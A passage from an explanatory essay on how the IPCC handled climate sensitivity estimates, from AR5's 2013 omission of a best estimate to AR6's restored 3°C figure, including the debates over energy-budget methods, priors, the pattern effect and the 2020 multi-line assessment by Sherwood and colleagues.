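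Statistical choices such as the prior especially affected the upper end of the observational ranges. A prior that seems neutral about ECS is far from neutral about feedbacks. Suppose researchers consider ECS values from 1 to 10°C. If they treat all these values as equally probable, the chance that ECS exceeds 4.5°C is 61% before they look at the data. If they instead treat all the corresponding values of the feedback parameter as equally probable, the chance is only 14%. The IPCC had warned in AR4 that such a difference can carry over into the results.

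Lewis had made this a central issue in a separate 2013 paper. He reanalysed data that Forest and colleagues had used, with a prior designed to give the same answer whether one works with ECS or with feedbacks. This lowered the top of the 5–95% range to 3.6°C. He then revised the method, dropped the upper-atmosphere data and added six more years of data, and the range narrowed to 1.2–2.2°C. When he allowed for additional uncertainty in forcing and surface temperature, the upper limit rose to 3.0°C.

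Forest's group also corrected its analysis, but adding nine more years of data hardly changed its results. The IPCC admitted that it did not fully understand the differences. It also warned that the kind of prior Lewis used can make the most probable value differ greatly from the value that best fits the data. Lewis's criticism of uniform priors was sound, and others had made it before him, but it did not establish that 1.2–2.2°C was the right range.

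Climate Audit, a blog critical of the IPCC, made a related complaint in *Does the observational evidence in AR5 support its/the CMIP5 models’ TCR ranges?* (2013). Besides objecting to the priors, the post pointed out that one study in AR5's comparison of TCR estimates, by Rogelj and colleagues, had been built to reproduce AR4's ECS range. The study therefore can't independently support AR4's assessment. AR5's chapter 10 does disclose that the study relied on a consensus distribution.

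### Whether the formula measures the right quantity

Even with perfect data, the energy-budget formula might give too low a value, because it assumes that feedbacks stay constant as the planet warms. In some models they change, so the sensitivity inferred from the first century of warming is lower than the eventual ECS. According to chapter 12, extrapolating from the first century would underestimate long-term warming by 30% in one British model, although other models showed almost no effect. Otto and colleagues described their formula as giving a lower bound on the fully equilibrated value. Research on the pattern effect, summarised by Armour (2017), later made this objection much stronger.

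Gaps in the temperature record may also have lowered the result. Piers Forster, a co-author of the calculation by Otto and colleagues, made this point after AR5 in *Comments on the GWPF climate sensitivity report*. He was replying to Lewis and a co-author, who had criticised the IPCC for giving too little weight to observations. The temperature record used in that calculation had poor coverage in places such as the Arctic, which was warming fast. When researchers sampled the CMIP5 models only where the observations had coverage, models and observations gave similar ranges for ECS and TCR.

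One reader of Forster's post objected that the models might be too warm in the missing regions. Others replied that satellites, buoys and weather stations confirmed the rapid Arctic warming. In the comments, Forster said the size of the effect surprised him and took it as a sign that the energy-budget techniques were not very robust. He also stressed that these techniques, like all other methods, depend on a model, though a much simpler one.

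### Why overlapping ranges were not enough

Changing feedbacks and missing Arctic data suggested that 2.0°C was too low, while shared model biases may have made 3.2°C too high. Researchers in 2013 could not say how much each contributed to the gap.

An assessor who trusted the energy budget and one who trusted the climate models could both have called a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C likely, since the term requires a probability of only 66%. Most estimates overlapped between 2 and 3°C, and most of the probability in each was between 1.5 and 4.5°C. If one treats the errors in the inputs of Otto and colleagues as independent bell curves, the energy-budget formula roughly reproduces their interval and puts about 78% of the probability between 1.5 and 4.5°C, 19% below and 3 or 4% above. Nearly all the CMIP5 models were also within that range.

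To give a central value, the IPCC would have had to decide how much to trust the climate models relative to the energy-budget estimate. Weighting the models' 3.2°C and the energy budget's 2.0°C equally gives an average of 2.6°C. Giving the models three times the weight raises it to 2.9°C, and doing the reverse lowers it to 2.3°C. Fasullo argued similarly in 2014 that no single approach deserved high confidence, and that the differences between the methods' ranges undermined attempts to give one best estimate.

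Combining the distributions mathematically would not have avoided the problem. Some researchers had done so by using the result from one line of evidence as the prior for another, which gave narrower ranges. This works only if the lines are independent and the errors in each are fully accounted for. If two lines share a bias, the calculation counts the same mistake twice and the result looks more certain than it is. The IPCC still found no consensus in the literature on a formal method for combining the evidence.

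The evidence also did not fully agree on the range. Interpolating between the percentiles published by Lewis and Curry puts roughly 40% of the probability below 1.5°C, so someone who relied on their estimate alone could not have called 1.5 to 4.5°C likely. The range fairly represented the evidence only for those who gave the other lines of evidence some credence.

The conflict was much smaller for TCR. The CMIP5 models had a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 2.4°C, and Otto and colleagues found 0.9 to 2.0°C from the 2000s and 0.7 to 2.5°C from 1970–2009. They suggested that the most responsive models might be inconsistent with recent observations, but the IPCC judged that the two kinds of evidence agreed well, unlike for ECS. One reason is that TCR depends less on uncertain quantities such as aerosol forcing. If that forcing is −1.4 instead of −0.9 W/m², the energy-budget estimate of TCR rises from 1.3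 to 1.8°C, while that of ECS rises from 2.0 to 3.2°C.

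## The 2013 decision to give a range without a best estimate

In AR5 the IPCC lowered the bottom of the likely range from 2 to 1.5°C, kept the top at 4.5°C and gave no best estimate. It did not choose between the energy-budget estimate of 2.0°C and the climate models' average of 3.2°C.

### The statement and its footnote

The Summary for Policymakers in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2013* (2013), the first volume of AR5, makes three claims about ECS.

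| ECS | Likelihood | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4.5°C | Likely | At least 66% | High |
| Below 1°C | Extremely unlikely | At most 5% | High |
| Above 6°C | Very unlikely | At most 10% | Medium |

In a footnote to these claims, the IPCC added that no best estimate "can now be given" because the values disagree "across assessed lines of evidence and studies". The word "now" alludes to AR4, which had given a best estimate of about 3°C. In the main text, the IPCC compared both ends of the new range with AR4's but did not mention AR4's best estimate, so a reader who skipped the footnote would not have learned that it had been dropped.

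The three claims allow the median to be almost anywhere in the likely range. It has to be inside that range because at most 34% of the probability can be outside it. Experts with medians of 1.8°C and 4°C could both have agreed with the statement.

The IPCC assigned a likelihood to values above 6°C with only medium confidence, although its guidance reserves likelihoods for findings with high or very high confidence. It evidently thought a shaky probability for the upper tail was more useful than none, yet it gave no best estimate for the central value.

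### From the drafts to the approval session

The surviving documents suggest that the authors made the decision, and that governments later left it alone.

The IPCC's *Expert and Government Review Comments* on the second draft show that the summary's section on feedbacks later changed considerably. The British government complained that the section dealt mainly with water vapour and asked for something on the energy budget. The authors rewrote it, retitled it to refer to quantifying the climate system's responses, and put the energy budget in its headline statement. Stephen Schwartz, an American reviewer, objected that the draft relied almost entirely on climate modelling and left out important advances in observation and theory. The authors replied that the summary was the wrong place to single out studies and that key messages had to come from the chapters.

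The IPCC considered research available up to 15 March 2013 and sent the final draft to governments on 7 June. The best estimate had apparently been removed by then. The Cato Institute, an American think tank critical of climate regulation, quoted an account of the new draft in which the lower end of the range was 1.5°C and the "most likely" figure "has been scrapped". Cato's blog post presents this account as unconfirmed, so it presumably predates the IPCC's publication of the summary.

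The British government then asked, in the IPCC's *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers*, why there were no best estimates of how much greenhouse gases and other causes had contributed to warming since 1951. The approved summary does give a best estimate of the total human contribution, about equal to the observed warming. The authors were therefore willing to print a central value where they thought the evidence supported one.

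Delegates met the authors in Stockholm from 23 September and finished on the morning of the 27th. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2013* (2013), the discussion of ECS was about the lower bound. Australia, the Netherlands and others thought a lower bound below AR4's 2°C might confuse policymakers, and suggested adding that the new bound was the same as in earlier assessments. The authors replied that a comparison with each earlier report would be difficult, and the meeting agreed to state that the upper limit was the same as in AR4.

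The Bulletin's passage on ECS does not mention the footnote or any argument about a best estimate. This is weak evidence that nobody raised the issue, because the passage condenses a long discussion into two sentences. Delegates did argue about central values for future CO2 emissions. China, Kenya and Venezuela thought it confusing to print averages as well as ranges, and Germany disagreed.

The IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2013) provides stronger evidence. In it, the co-chairs presented the corrections that brought the chapters into line with the approved summary, and stated that none of them altered a substantive finding of the 7 June draft. Deleting a best estimate of ECS from the chapters would surely have been a substantive change, so if the co-chairs were right, governments did not force the authors to do so in Stockholm. It remains unclear exactly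 when the authors decided not to give a best estimate, and who argued for that decision.

### The reasons in the Technical Summary

The Technical Summary, which governments accepted without approving it line by line, explains more fully the lack of agreement that the footnote gave as the reason. Climate models with sensitivities in the upper part of the likely range reproduced today's climate very well, but the observed warming of the surface and ocean fitted best with sensitivities in the lower part.

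They gave a second reason, not included in the footnote, which was a better understanding of the uncertainties in estimates from observed warming. They wrote that the most likely value in such estimates was sensitive to errors in the observations and models, to natural variability and to the choice of prior. They added that studies defined "best estimate" and "most likely value" in different ways.

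The second reason shows that the IPCC authors had a specific doubt about the lower estimates, whose central values they thought changed too easily. They also had doubts about the models, which they noted still had difficulty simulating clouds. Someone who read only the footnote could have concluded that the evidence was evenly split.

The Technical Summary also explains how the authors could be more confident in the range while less willing to name a value within it. Observed warming and past climates alone supported 1.5 to 4.5°C with medium confidence. Models and feedback analysis supported 2 to 4.5°C. Because the two ranges largely overlapped, the authors used expert judgement to assign high confidence to the wider one.

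The IPCC also gave no central value for the transient climate response (TCR), only a likely range of 1.0 to 2.5°C. It considered the evidence on TCR to be in good agreement, so disagreement between methods does not explain this omission. The footnote does not cover TCR, and the Technical Summary gives no reason for leaving out the value.

### What others inferred about motive

The IPCC released the summary on a Friday and the rest of the report the following Monday. Over the weekend, readers had only the footnote to explain why the 3°C best estimate was missing. The social scientist Warren Pearce collected some of the first reactions in *Just one number*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, on the day the summary came out.

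Marcel Crok, a Dutch science journalist, accused the IPCC of "hiding good news from policy makers". He assumed that a new best estimate would have fallen along with the lower bound. The blogger Andrew Montford called the omission "disreputable" because he saw no discussion of how climate models had performed against observed temperatures.

Crok's assumption was reasonable, since any compromise between 2.0 and 3.2°C that gave the energy budget substantial weight would have been below 3°C. But that doesn't mean the authors wanted to conceal a lower estimate. They lowered the bottom of the range in the main text of the summary, and explained in the Technical Summary that studies of observed warming were the reason. They probably wouldn't have done either if they had been determined to suppress low estimates. Crok's complaint about presentation is stronger than his complaint about motive, because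 noting the lack of a best estimate in a footnote made it easy to overlook.

Montford was partly mistaken. The approved summary acknowledges that models and observations differed over 1998–2012, and that some models may have responded too strongly to greenhouse gases. The second point was included because Saudi Arabia pressed for it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the authors advised against including it, saying that the research was inconclusive and any overestimate was too small to explain the slowdown. Germany and the United Kingdom objected the next morning that the meeting had overlooked their opposition, but the sentence stayed. On this point, at least, the approval session made the summary more open about possible faults in the models, but the IPCC did not connect the point to climate sensitivity.

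Other readers thought the omission was an improvement. Pearce suggested that perhaps the IPCC should never have published a best estimate. He drew on the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who argued that politicians ask experts for a single number partly to pass on responsibility for their own decisions. Mike Hulme, a climate researcher, welcomed disagreement in an IPCC report and thought it had as much public value as consensus. One commenter on Making Science Public disagreed, pointing out that a range alone does not show how the probability is distributed inside it. He could not see why anyone would prefer less information.

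### The alternatives

The authors had at least four other options, and none was clearly wrong.

The IPCC could have kept 3°C as its best estimate. Dana Nuccitelli, who writes for Skeptical Science, argued for this in the comments on Pearce's post. He said that complex models and past climates both pointed to about 3°C, and that only the studies of recent warming, which he considered less reliable, gave lower values. Keeping the old value would also have spared users a change that later research might reverse. But the evidence from past climates in AR5 did not single out 3°C. To keep that value, the IPCC would have had to conclude that the energy-budget estimate, rather than the other evidence, was wrong. In 2013 it had several reasons to suspect this but could not demonstrate it.

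A lower best estimate, such as the 2.5°C in the 1990 report, would have shown users which way the new evidence pointed. It would also have reduced AR4's best estimate of eventual warming at 550 parts per million of CO2 from 2.9 to about 2.4°C. But the IPCC would have based this change on estimates whose central values it did not trust, and on a weighting between methods that nobody had justified.

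A third option was to print a value for each line of evidence. Pearce compared this to the US Supreme Court, which publishes dissenting opinions next to the majority judgment. Most of the material was already in the Technical Summary, where a figure groups the results by method. But many studies of past climates gave no central value, and those that did defined it in different ways. Advocates on each side would also have quoted whichever number suited them, though they did that anyway. Even so, a single sentence in the footnote, saying that observed warming suggested about 2°C and the models about 3°C, would have answered most of Crok's complaint.

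Finally, the IPCC could have published a combined distribution, with peaks near 2°C and 3°C to represent the disagreement. This would have given users the most information, but the two sets of estimates were too broad to produce two peaks. A mixture of two equally weighted bell curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Each set had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8°C, so the centres would have had to be more than about 1.6°C apart, but they were 1.2°C apart.

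We can represent the energy budget by a lopsided curve fitted to the interval from Otto and colleagues, and the models by a bell curve around 3.2°C. A weighted combination of the two has a single broad hump that is nearly flat between 2 and 3°C. The table shows how the result changes when the weights vary slightly.

| Weight on energy budget | Weight on models | Most probable ECS (°C) | Median ECS (°C) |
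|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 60% | 2.9 | 2.8 |

A small change in the weights moves the most probable value by 0.8°C, because the distribution is so flat near its peak. This supports the IPCC's reluctance in 2013 to name a most likely value, as AR4 had done with 3°C. The median moves by less than 0.2°C, so a best estimate defined as the median would have been much steadier, although stronger disagreement among experts about the weights would still have shifted it.

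### The objection that the evidence pointed lower

In March 2014 the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that opposes much climate policy, published *A Sensitive Matter* by Nicholas Lewis, one of Otto's co-authors, and Marcel Crok. They argued that estimates based on observations deserved more weight than those based on complex models, and that the best observational estimates put ECS at about 1.75°C. They claimed that the IPCC authors had the evidence for this in their own chapters but did not draw the conclusion, and that the Summary for Policymakers obscured it.

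Critics were right that the Summary for Policymakers leaves out the Technical Summary's acknowledgement that observed warming fits best with values in the lower part of the range. They could also point to the IPCC's projections of future warming, which do have central values. For the scenario with the highest emissions, the IPCC gave an average warming of 3.7°C by 2081–2100 relative to 1986–2005, which is the average of the CMIP5 models. The IPCC allowed for doubts about the models by calling their 5–95% range only "likely", which left more room for values outside it, but it did not move the centre of the range. Policymakers who looked only at projected temperatures therefore received a central value that depended on the models alone.

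Two other climate scientists, Jonathan Gregory and Ed Hawkins, contributed comments to Forster's reply. Forster and Gregory had developed the energy-budget techniques that Lewis and Crok relied on, but did not think them more trustworthy than other methods. Besides the gaps in Arctic data, Forster pointed to the short records, which leave so much uncertainty that it is hard to be very confident in any one best estimate. He also noted that the IPCC, unlike Lewis and Crok, had not judged some methods to be better than others.

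Their second criticism was that Lewis and Crok had projected future temperatures in *A Sensitive Matter* by scaling up TCR. Forster and colleagues had tested this shortcut on the CMIP5 models and found that it gave less warming than the models themselves produced, especially in low-emissions scenarios.

Forster also stressed how much warming would follow from the critics' own figures. With the highest emissions, those figures implied another 2.1°C by 2081–2100 on top of the 0.8°C that had already occurred, or about 2.9°C in total. The IPCC's average projection for the same scenario, measured from the late 19th century, is about 4.3°C. Both are well above the 2°C limit governments had agreed on, but they differ enough that a policymaker would want to know which was more credible.

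Hawkins told readers that Lewis and Crok were "part of the consensus" because their estimates were within the IPCC's range. One reader replied that anyone on the street could say that sensitivity was somewhere in a range that had hardly changed in 35 years. He wrote that if climate scientists disliked the narrower estimate, they should offer a better one.

The reply shows that the low estimates were fragile, which is a good reason not to adopt 1.75°C, but it does not show that they were wrong. The defence that the IPCC favoured no method holds for ECS but not for the projections, whose central value came from the models.

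### The objection that the lower bound should have stayed

Others thought the IPCC had already conceded too much to the low estimates. Of all the lines of evidence, only observed warming gave a reason to move the lower bound below 2°C. The IPCC itself reported that models with sensitivities below 2°C had great difficulty producing a credible present-day climate. A reader of Forster's post pointed to the narrower range from the PALAEOSENS project, which put 68% of the probability between 2.2 and 4.8°C. One could ask why the IPCC used the energy-budget studies to move the bound if it distrusted them too much to adopt their central value.

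The energy-budget estimate by Otto and colleagues puts about half the probability below 2°C and slightly under half between 2 and 4.5°C, which was AR4's likely range. Anyone who relied on that estimate alone could not have called the range likely. The climate models put about 90% of the probability in that range, if one treats their spread as a distribution. Weighting the two equally gives the range a probability of nearly 70%, just enough for "likely".

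The IPCC had to reduce the lower bound only if it wanted a range that each line of evidence supported separately, rather than one supported by the evidence as a whole. It claimed this separate support for 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC therefore did not have to decide how much to trust each method, but one disputed line of evidence could widen the range. The bound and the best estimate also followed different rules, since a single method could move the bound but a best estimate required all the methods to agree.

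### What users did without a best estimate

Many calculations need a single value of ECS or a full distribution, so people found substitutes. The simplest was the midpoint of the range. By coincidence, cutting the lower bound to 1.5°C had moved the midpoint from 3.25°C to 3.0°C, so readers who used it arrived at AR4's best estimate without any new evidence for it.

In the same Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC also gave a range without a best estimate for the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted as CO2. The likely range was 0.8 to 2.5°C. The summary then gave limits on total emissions that would keep the warming from CO2 below 2°C: about 1,560 billion tonnes of carbon for a chance of more than 33%, 1,210 billion for more than 50%, and 1,000 billion for more than 66%. Dividing 2°C by 1,210 billion tonnes gives 1.65°C per 1,000 billion, which is the midpoint of the likely range.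 A bell curve around that midpoint, with the ends of the range one standard deviation away, reproduces all three limits almost exactly. Governments wanted to know the odds of staying below 2°C, and the IPCC could not calculate them without choosing a centre and a shape for the distribution.

Working Group III, which assesses ways to reduce emissions, kept AR4's view of ECS in its 2014 volume of AR5, although Working Group I had declined to give a best estimate in its 2013 volume. Working Group III estimated the warming in hundreds of emission scenarios with MAGICC, a simple climate model that imitates complex ones. MAGICC's distribution of climate sensitivity came from AR4 and was centred on about 3°C.

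The US government did the same when it estimated the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. In 2010 an interagency group adopted a distribution for ECS based on AR4, with a median of 3°C and two-thirds of the probability between 2 and 4.5°C. The group kept it when updating its estimates in 2013 and 2016. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies advised the group against revising only the distribution in the short term, because this would not improve the estimates much.

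Neither group contradicted AR5. AR5's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C contains AR4's range of 2 to 4.5°C, so any distribution that makes AR4's range likely makes AR5's likely too. Since almost any median was consistent with AR5, users had no strong reason to give up the one they already had. But the economist William Nordhaus lowered ECS from 3.2°C to 2.9°C in the 2013 version of DICE, his widely used model of the climate and the economy.

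### Whether lower sensitivity would have changed policy

*Implications of potentially lower climate sensitivity on climate projections and policy* (Rogelj, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2014) examined how much would change if the low estimates were right. If emissions stayed near their current level, a much lower sensitivity would delay crossing 2°C by about a decade. Alternatively, governments could limit warming to 1.5°C with roughly the emission cuts they then expected to need for 2°C.

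Rogelj and colleagues considered it just as plausible that sensitivity was at the upper end of the IPCC's range. They concluded that limiting warming to 2°C or less would require strong emissions cuts over the century. This is because warming depends mainly on the total amount of CO2 emitted. A lower sensitivity allows a larger total, but still a finite one, so emissions eventually have to fall close to zero. Sensitivity affects how soon that must happen. The missing best estimate therefore mattered little to a government deciding whether to begin cutting emissions, but more to one deciding how fast to cut them or how much to spend.

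Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015) asked in *Climate sensitivity uncertainty* whether the IPCC's two changes were good news economically. Lowering the bottom of the range makes mild warming more probable, but it also makes the outcome more uncertain. That uncertainty is harmful when damage grows faster than temperature, because an unexpectedly hot outcome then does more harm than an equally unexpected mild one does good. They found that under reasonable assumptions lowering the bound could make society worse off on balance. Removing the best estimate could too, because it suggests that the probability is less concentrated in the middle of the range.

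To illustrate the argument about the lower bound, suppose a user assumes that ECS has a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and fits it first to AR4's likely range and then to AR5's.

| | Fitted to 2–4.5°C | Fitted to 1.5–4.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Median ECS | 3.0°C | 2.6°C |
| Probability above 6°C | 5% | 7% |
| Average damage, if damage rises with the square of warming | 100 | 101 |
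| Average damage, if damage rises with the cube of warming | 100 | 128 |

The fitted distribution for AR5 agrees with all three of the IPCC's claims about ECS. Its median is 0.4°C lower than AR4's, but the probability of more than 6°C is higher because the wider range puts more probability in both tails. These two effects almost cancel if damage rises with the square of warming, as in DICE, but if damage rises with the cube, average damage increases by more than a quarter.

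But the increase comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The IPCC lowered the bound because of evidence for low sensitivities, and it had no new evidence for high ones. A user who changed only the lower half of the distribution would have found that average damage fell.

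## How the 2021 report restored a best estimate of 3°C

In AR6 the IPCC restored a best estimate of 3°C for ECS and halved the width of the likely range. In 2013 the main obstacle to a best estimate had been the energy-budget estimate of about 2°C. By 2021 researchers could explain much of why it was so low, and the other lines of evidence agreed more closely.

The table compares AR5's statement with the one that Forster and colleagues give in the AR6 chapter.

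| | AR5 (2013) | AR6 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | None | 3°C |
| Likely range | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5–4°C |
| Very likely | Below 6°C | 2–5°C |
| Firmest lower limit | Extremely unlikely below 1°C | Virtually certain above 1.5°C |

The IPCC has high confidence in all of AR6's climate sensitivity figures except the upper limit of 5°C, in which it has medium confidence because the evidence could not rule out higher values. AR6's very likely ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so there is about one chance in 20 that sensitivity is above 5°C, and the same chance that it is below the range's lower limit. The IPCC also gave a best estimate of 1.8°C for the transient climate response (TCR), with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C.

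### What researchers had learned about clouds

Clouds had been the largest source of uncertainty since the Charney report, and low clouds over the subtropical oceans contributed the most. These clouds are too small for global models to simulate directly. After 2013, researchers combined satellite observations with simulations detailed enough to represent them, and found strong evidence that these clouds amplify warming.

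Forster and colleagues put the total cloud feedback at +0.42 W/m² per degree, with a very likely range of −0.10 to +0.94. The range was about half as wide as in AR5, and they now judged it very unlikely that changes in clouds would reduce warming overall.

The formula ECS = F / (−λ) shows how much the cloud feedback matters. The estimate from physical processes has a feedback parameter of −1.16 and an ECS of 3.4°C. If clouds had no net effect, the feedback parameter would be −1.58 and ECS would be about 2.5°C. Across the range for the cloud feedback, with everything else unchanged, ECS would run from 2.3°C to 6.1°C. The new research therefore gave good reason to doubt very low sensitivities but did much less to exclude high ones.

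### The pattern effect

The energy-budget formula assumes that each degree of warming changes the planet's energy balance by the same amount, regardless of location. In fact, the change depends on where the warming occurs. This is called the pattern effect, and it works mainly through the tropical Pacific.

1. In the western Pacific, warm air rises high into the atmosphere. When the sea surface warms there, the heat spreads aloft across the whole tropics.
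2. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, air sinks. Warmer air aloft strengthens the temperature inversion, the warm layer that acts as a lid on the moist air near the surface. More low cloud forms under a stronger lid and reflects more sunlight.
3. Warming in the west therefore makes the planet lose energy efficiently, through both the extra cloud and the extra heat that the warmer upper air radiates to space.
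4. When the eastern Pacific itself warms, the heat stays near the surface. The lid weakens, low cloud thins out, and the planet absorbs more sunlight.

Since 1870 the western Pacific has warmed a lot, while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little. Parts of both have cooled since 1980, and low cloud over the eastern tropical Pacific has increased. The pattern of warming over the historical record has therefore limited further warming unusually well. Forster and colleagues expect the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean to catch up eventually, which would make the feedback parameter less negative. They have high confidence in this direction of change but low confidence that it will happen this century.

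To measure the effect, Andrews and colleagues (2018) ran six atmospheric models with the sea temperatures observed since 1870 and compared each model's feedback parameter with its value after a quadrupling of CO2. In all six, the parameter was less negative under quadrupled CO2, by 0.6 W/m² per degree on average and by 0.3 to 1.0 in individual models. Energy-budget estimates of sensitivity can therefore be far too low. When researchers applied the energy-budget formula to one American model's simulation of the historical period, they got 1.8°C, but the model's sensitivity is 5.0°C.

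Models that calculate their own sea temperatures give a much smaller correction, around 0.1. Most of them fail to reproduce the observed pattern, so the pattern in their simulated past already resembles the one in their simulated future. The correction also depends on which record of sea temperatures is used. Lewis and Mauritsen (2021) found a smaller value in two other models with a different dataset. AR6 settled on 0.5, with a range from 0 to 1.0 and low confidence in the upper end.

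### The energy budget recalculated

The pattern effect was not the only reason for the low values of 2013. AR6 also had better inputs for the formula.

| | Otto and colleagues, 2013 | AR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | 1860–1879 and the 2000s | 1850–1900 and 2006–2019 |
| Warming (°C) | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Change in forcing (W/m²) | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| Change in heat uptake (W/m²) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Forcing from doubled CO2 (W/m²) | 3.44 | 3.93 |
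| ECS with constant feedbacks (°C) | 2.0 (1.2–3.9) | 2.5 (1.6–4.8) |

Some of the additional warming had happened since the 2000s. The rest came from better records, including fuller coverage of the Arctic. Piers Forster had pointed out the gap in Arctic coverage in his reply to Lewis and Crok. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, attribute about 0.1°C of the increase in estimated warming since AR5 to new methods and datasets. Without that 0.1°C, the formula would give an ECS of about 2.3°C instead of 2.5°C.

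Aerosols contributed about as much. AR6 put their forcing between 1750 and 2019 at −1.1 W/m², compared with −0.9 in AR5. With the older figure, the change in forcing would have been about 2.4 W/m² and ECS about 2.2°C.

AR6 then corrected for the pattern effect. The inputs in the table give a feedback parameter of −1.56. Adding a correction of 0.5 changes it to −1.06, which gives an ECS of about 3.7°C. Forster and colleagues carried the uncertainties through the whole calculation and report a median of 3.5°C and a range of 1.7 to 13.8°C. With the smaller correction of 0.1, the median is 2.7°C and the range is 1.7 to 5.9°C.

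The correction therefore removed the conflict with other evidence but made the record much less useful for ruling out high sensitivities. If the uncorrected feedback parameter is −0.8, adding 0.5 raises ECS from 4.9 to 13.1°C. AR5 had used observed warming to set an upper limit on ECS, but AR6 concluded that this was no longer possible.

### Colder and warmer climates

In 2013, past climates were useful mainly for ruling out extreme values of climate sensitivity. By 2021, researchers had better reconstructions of ice-age temperatures and of CO2 levels in periods too old for ice cores. This let them compare a cold climate with several warm ones, such as the Pliocene about three million years ago, when CO2 was between 350 and 425 parts per million.

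The main uncertainty in estimates of climate sensitivity from the last ice age is the effect of the ice sheets. In estimates from past warm periods it is the CO2 level, so an error in one set of estimates is unlikely to recur in the other. Studies of the last ice age gave central values of 2.6 and 3.8°C, and most studies of the warm periods gave 3.0 to 3.7°C.

Forster and colleagues averaged the studies within each group and then averaged the two groups, which gave 3.4°C. They got 3.3°C by averaging all the studies that had considered several sources of error. They had medium confidence in these values, and judged from past climates alone that ECS is likely below 4.5°C.

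AR6 reached this result by leaving out studies of the repeated ice ages of the past two million years or so, which gave much higher values, several of them above 5°C. AR6 had low confidence in these studies because the effect of the ice sheets was so uncertain, and because changes in the Earth's orbit affect temperature in ways the simple energy equation does not capture. The studies also implied that feedbacks vary with temperature in a way that was hard to reconcile with evidence from warmer climates. These are good reasons, but the central value would have been higher if AR6 had included the studies on equal terms.

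### Why explaining a bias differs from averaging

An invented example shows what the pattern effect contributed to the best estimate. Suppose one line of evidence gives a feedback parameter of −1.3 ± 0.4 and another gives −1.7 ± 0.5, with independent errors and margins of one standard deviation. If doubling CO2 produces a forcing of 4 W/m², the corresponding sensitivities are about 3.1 and 2.4°C.

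The standard way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error. The weights are 1/0.4² = 6.25 and 1/0.5² = 4, so the combined value is

(6.25 × −1.3 + 4 × −1.7) / 10.25 = −1.46

The combined error is 1/√10.25, or 0.31, which is smaller than either of the original errors. ECS is 4/1.46, or 2.7°C.

Now suppose researchers discover that the second estimate comes from a period with an unusual pattern of warming and needs a correction of +0.5, which makes it −1.2. The same calculation then gives a combined value of −1.26 and an ECS of 3.2°C.

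| | First estimate | Second estimate | Combined λ | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −1.3 ± 0.4 | −1.7 ± 0.5 | −1.46 ± 0.31 | 2.7°C |
| After the correction | −1.3 ± 0.4 | −1.2 ± 0.5 | −1.26 ± 0.31 | 3.2°C |

Averaging the two estimates could only have produced a value between 2.4 and 3.1°C, but correcting the bias moved the result above both. A panel that had averaged them before anyone understood the bias would have published a precise-looking 2.7°C, and the formula would have given the same error of 0.31 with or without the correction.

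The correction is uncertain, but giving it a standard deviation of 0.3, about what AR6's range implies, raises the combined error only from 0.31 to 0.33. Shared errors matter more. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the combined error is 0.38, hardly lower than with the first estimate alone.

### The assessment by Sherwood and colleagues

In both 2007 and 2013, the IPCC found no accepted formal method for combining the evidence. Scientists set out to develop one in 2015, at a World Climate Research Programme workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues completed the work in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020).

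They first chose a single quantity to estimate from all the evidence, because earlier studies had used different definitions, which caused some of their disagreements. Their quantity, S, is the warming for doubled CO2 extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of CO2. S is close to ECS, is easy to compute for climate models, and matters more than ECS for the coming century.

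For each line of evidence, they then estimated how probable that evidence would be at each plausible value of S. In statistics this is called a likelihood, which is different from the likelihood that the IPCC expresses with its scale of words.

- **Physical processes.** They estimated the individual feedbacks and their errors from observations, theory and detailed simulations, and added them up. They avoided taking the strength of a feedback from global models unless they could check it against other evidence.
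- **The historical record.** They used the energy budget, with a correction for the pattern effect.
- **Past climates.** They compared temperature with forcing in the last ice age and in the Pliocene. The ice-age evidence fitted best with a sensitivity of 2.6°C and the Pliocene evidence with 3.2°C.

They combined the likelihoods by multiplying them together and by a prior. A simplified case shows why this narrows the range even when no single line of evidence is decisive. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on whether S is above or below 2°C, and each line of evidence is four times as probable if S is above 2°C. One line leaves a 20% chance that S is below 2°C. Two independent lines reduce it to about 6%, and three to less than 2%.

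Sherwood and colleagues found a median of about 3.1°C. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and their 5–95% range was 2.3 to 4.7°C. All three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with values below 2°C, and the limited cooling of the last ice age was the best evidence against values above 4.5°C.

The authors knew that the three lines of evidence were not fully independent, because they had used climate models to help interpret all of them. They therefore looked for uncertainties shared by the lines and tested how the result would change if they made reasonable allowances for those uncertainties, or if a reader rejected an entire line of evidence.

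They also tested the effect of the prior. Their main calculation spread the initial probability evenly over feedbacks. An alternative spread it evenly over values of S and produced the highest results. Across all the tests, the 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C and the 5–95% range between 2.0 and 5.7°C. The choice of prior still affected the estimate, but no longer by several degrees, as it had in some earlier studies.

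### How the IPCC reached its own judgement

AR6 did not adopt this distribution. Forster and colleagues assessed four lines of evidence separately and then combined them by judgement. They used the work of Sherwood and colleagues as a guide and a check. All figures in the table are in °C.

| Line of evidence | Central value | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 |
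| Instrumental record | 2.5–3.5 | Above 2.2 | Above 1.8 |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4 | Below 4.5 | Above 1.5 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | None given | 1.5–5.0 |
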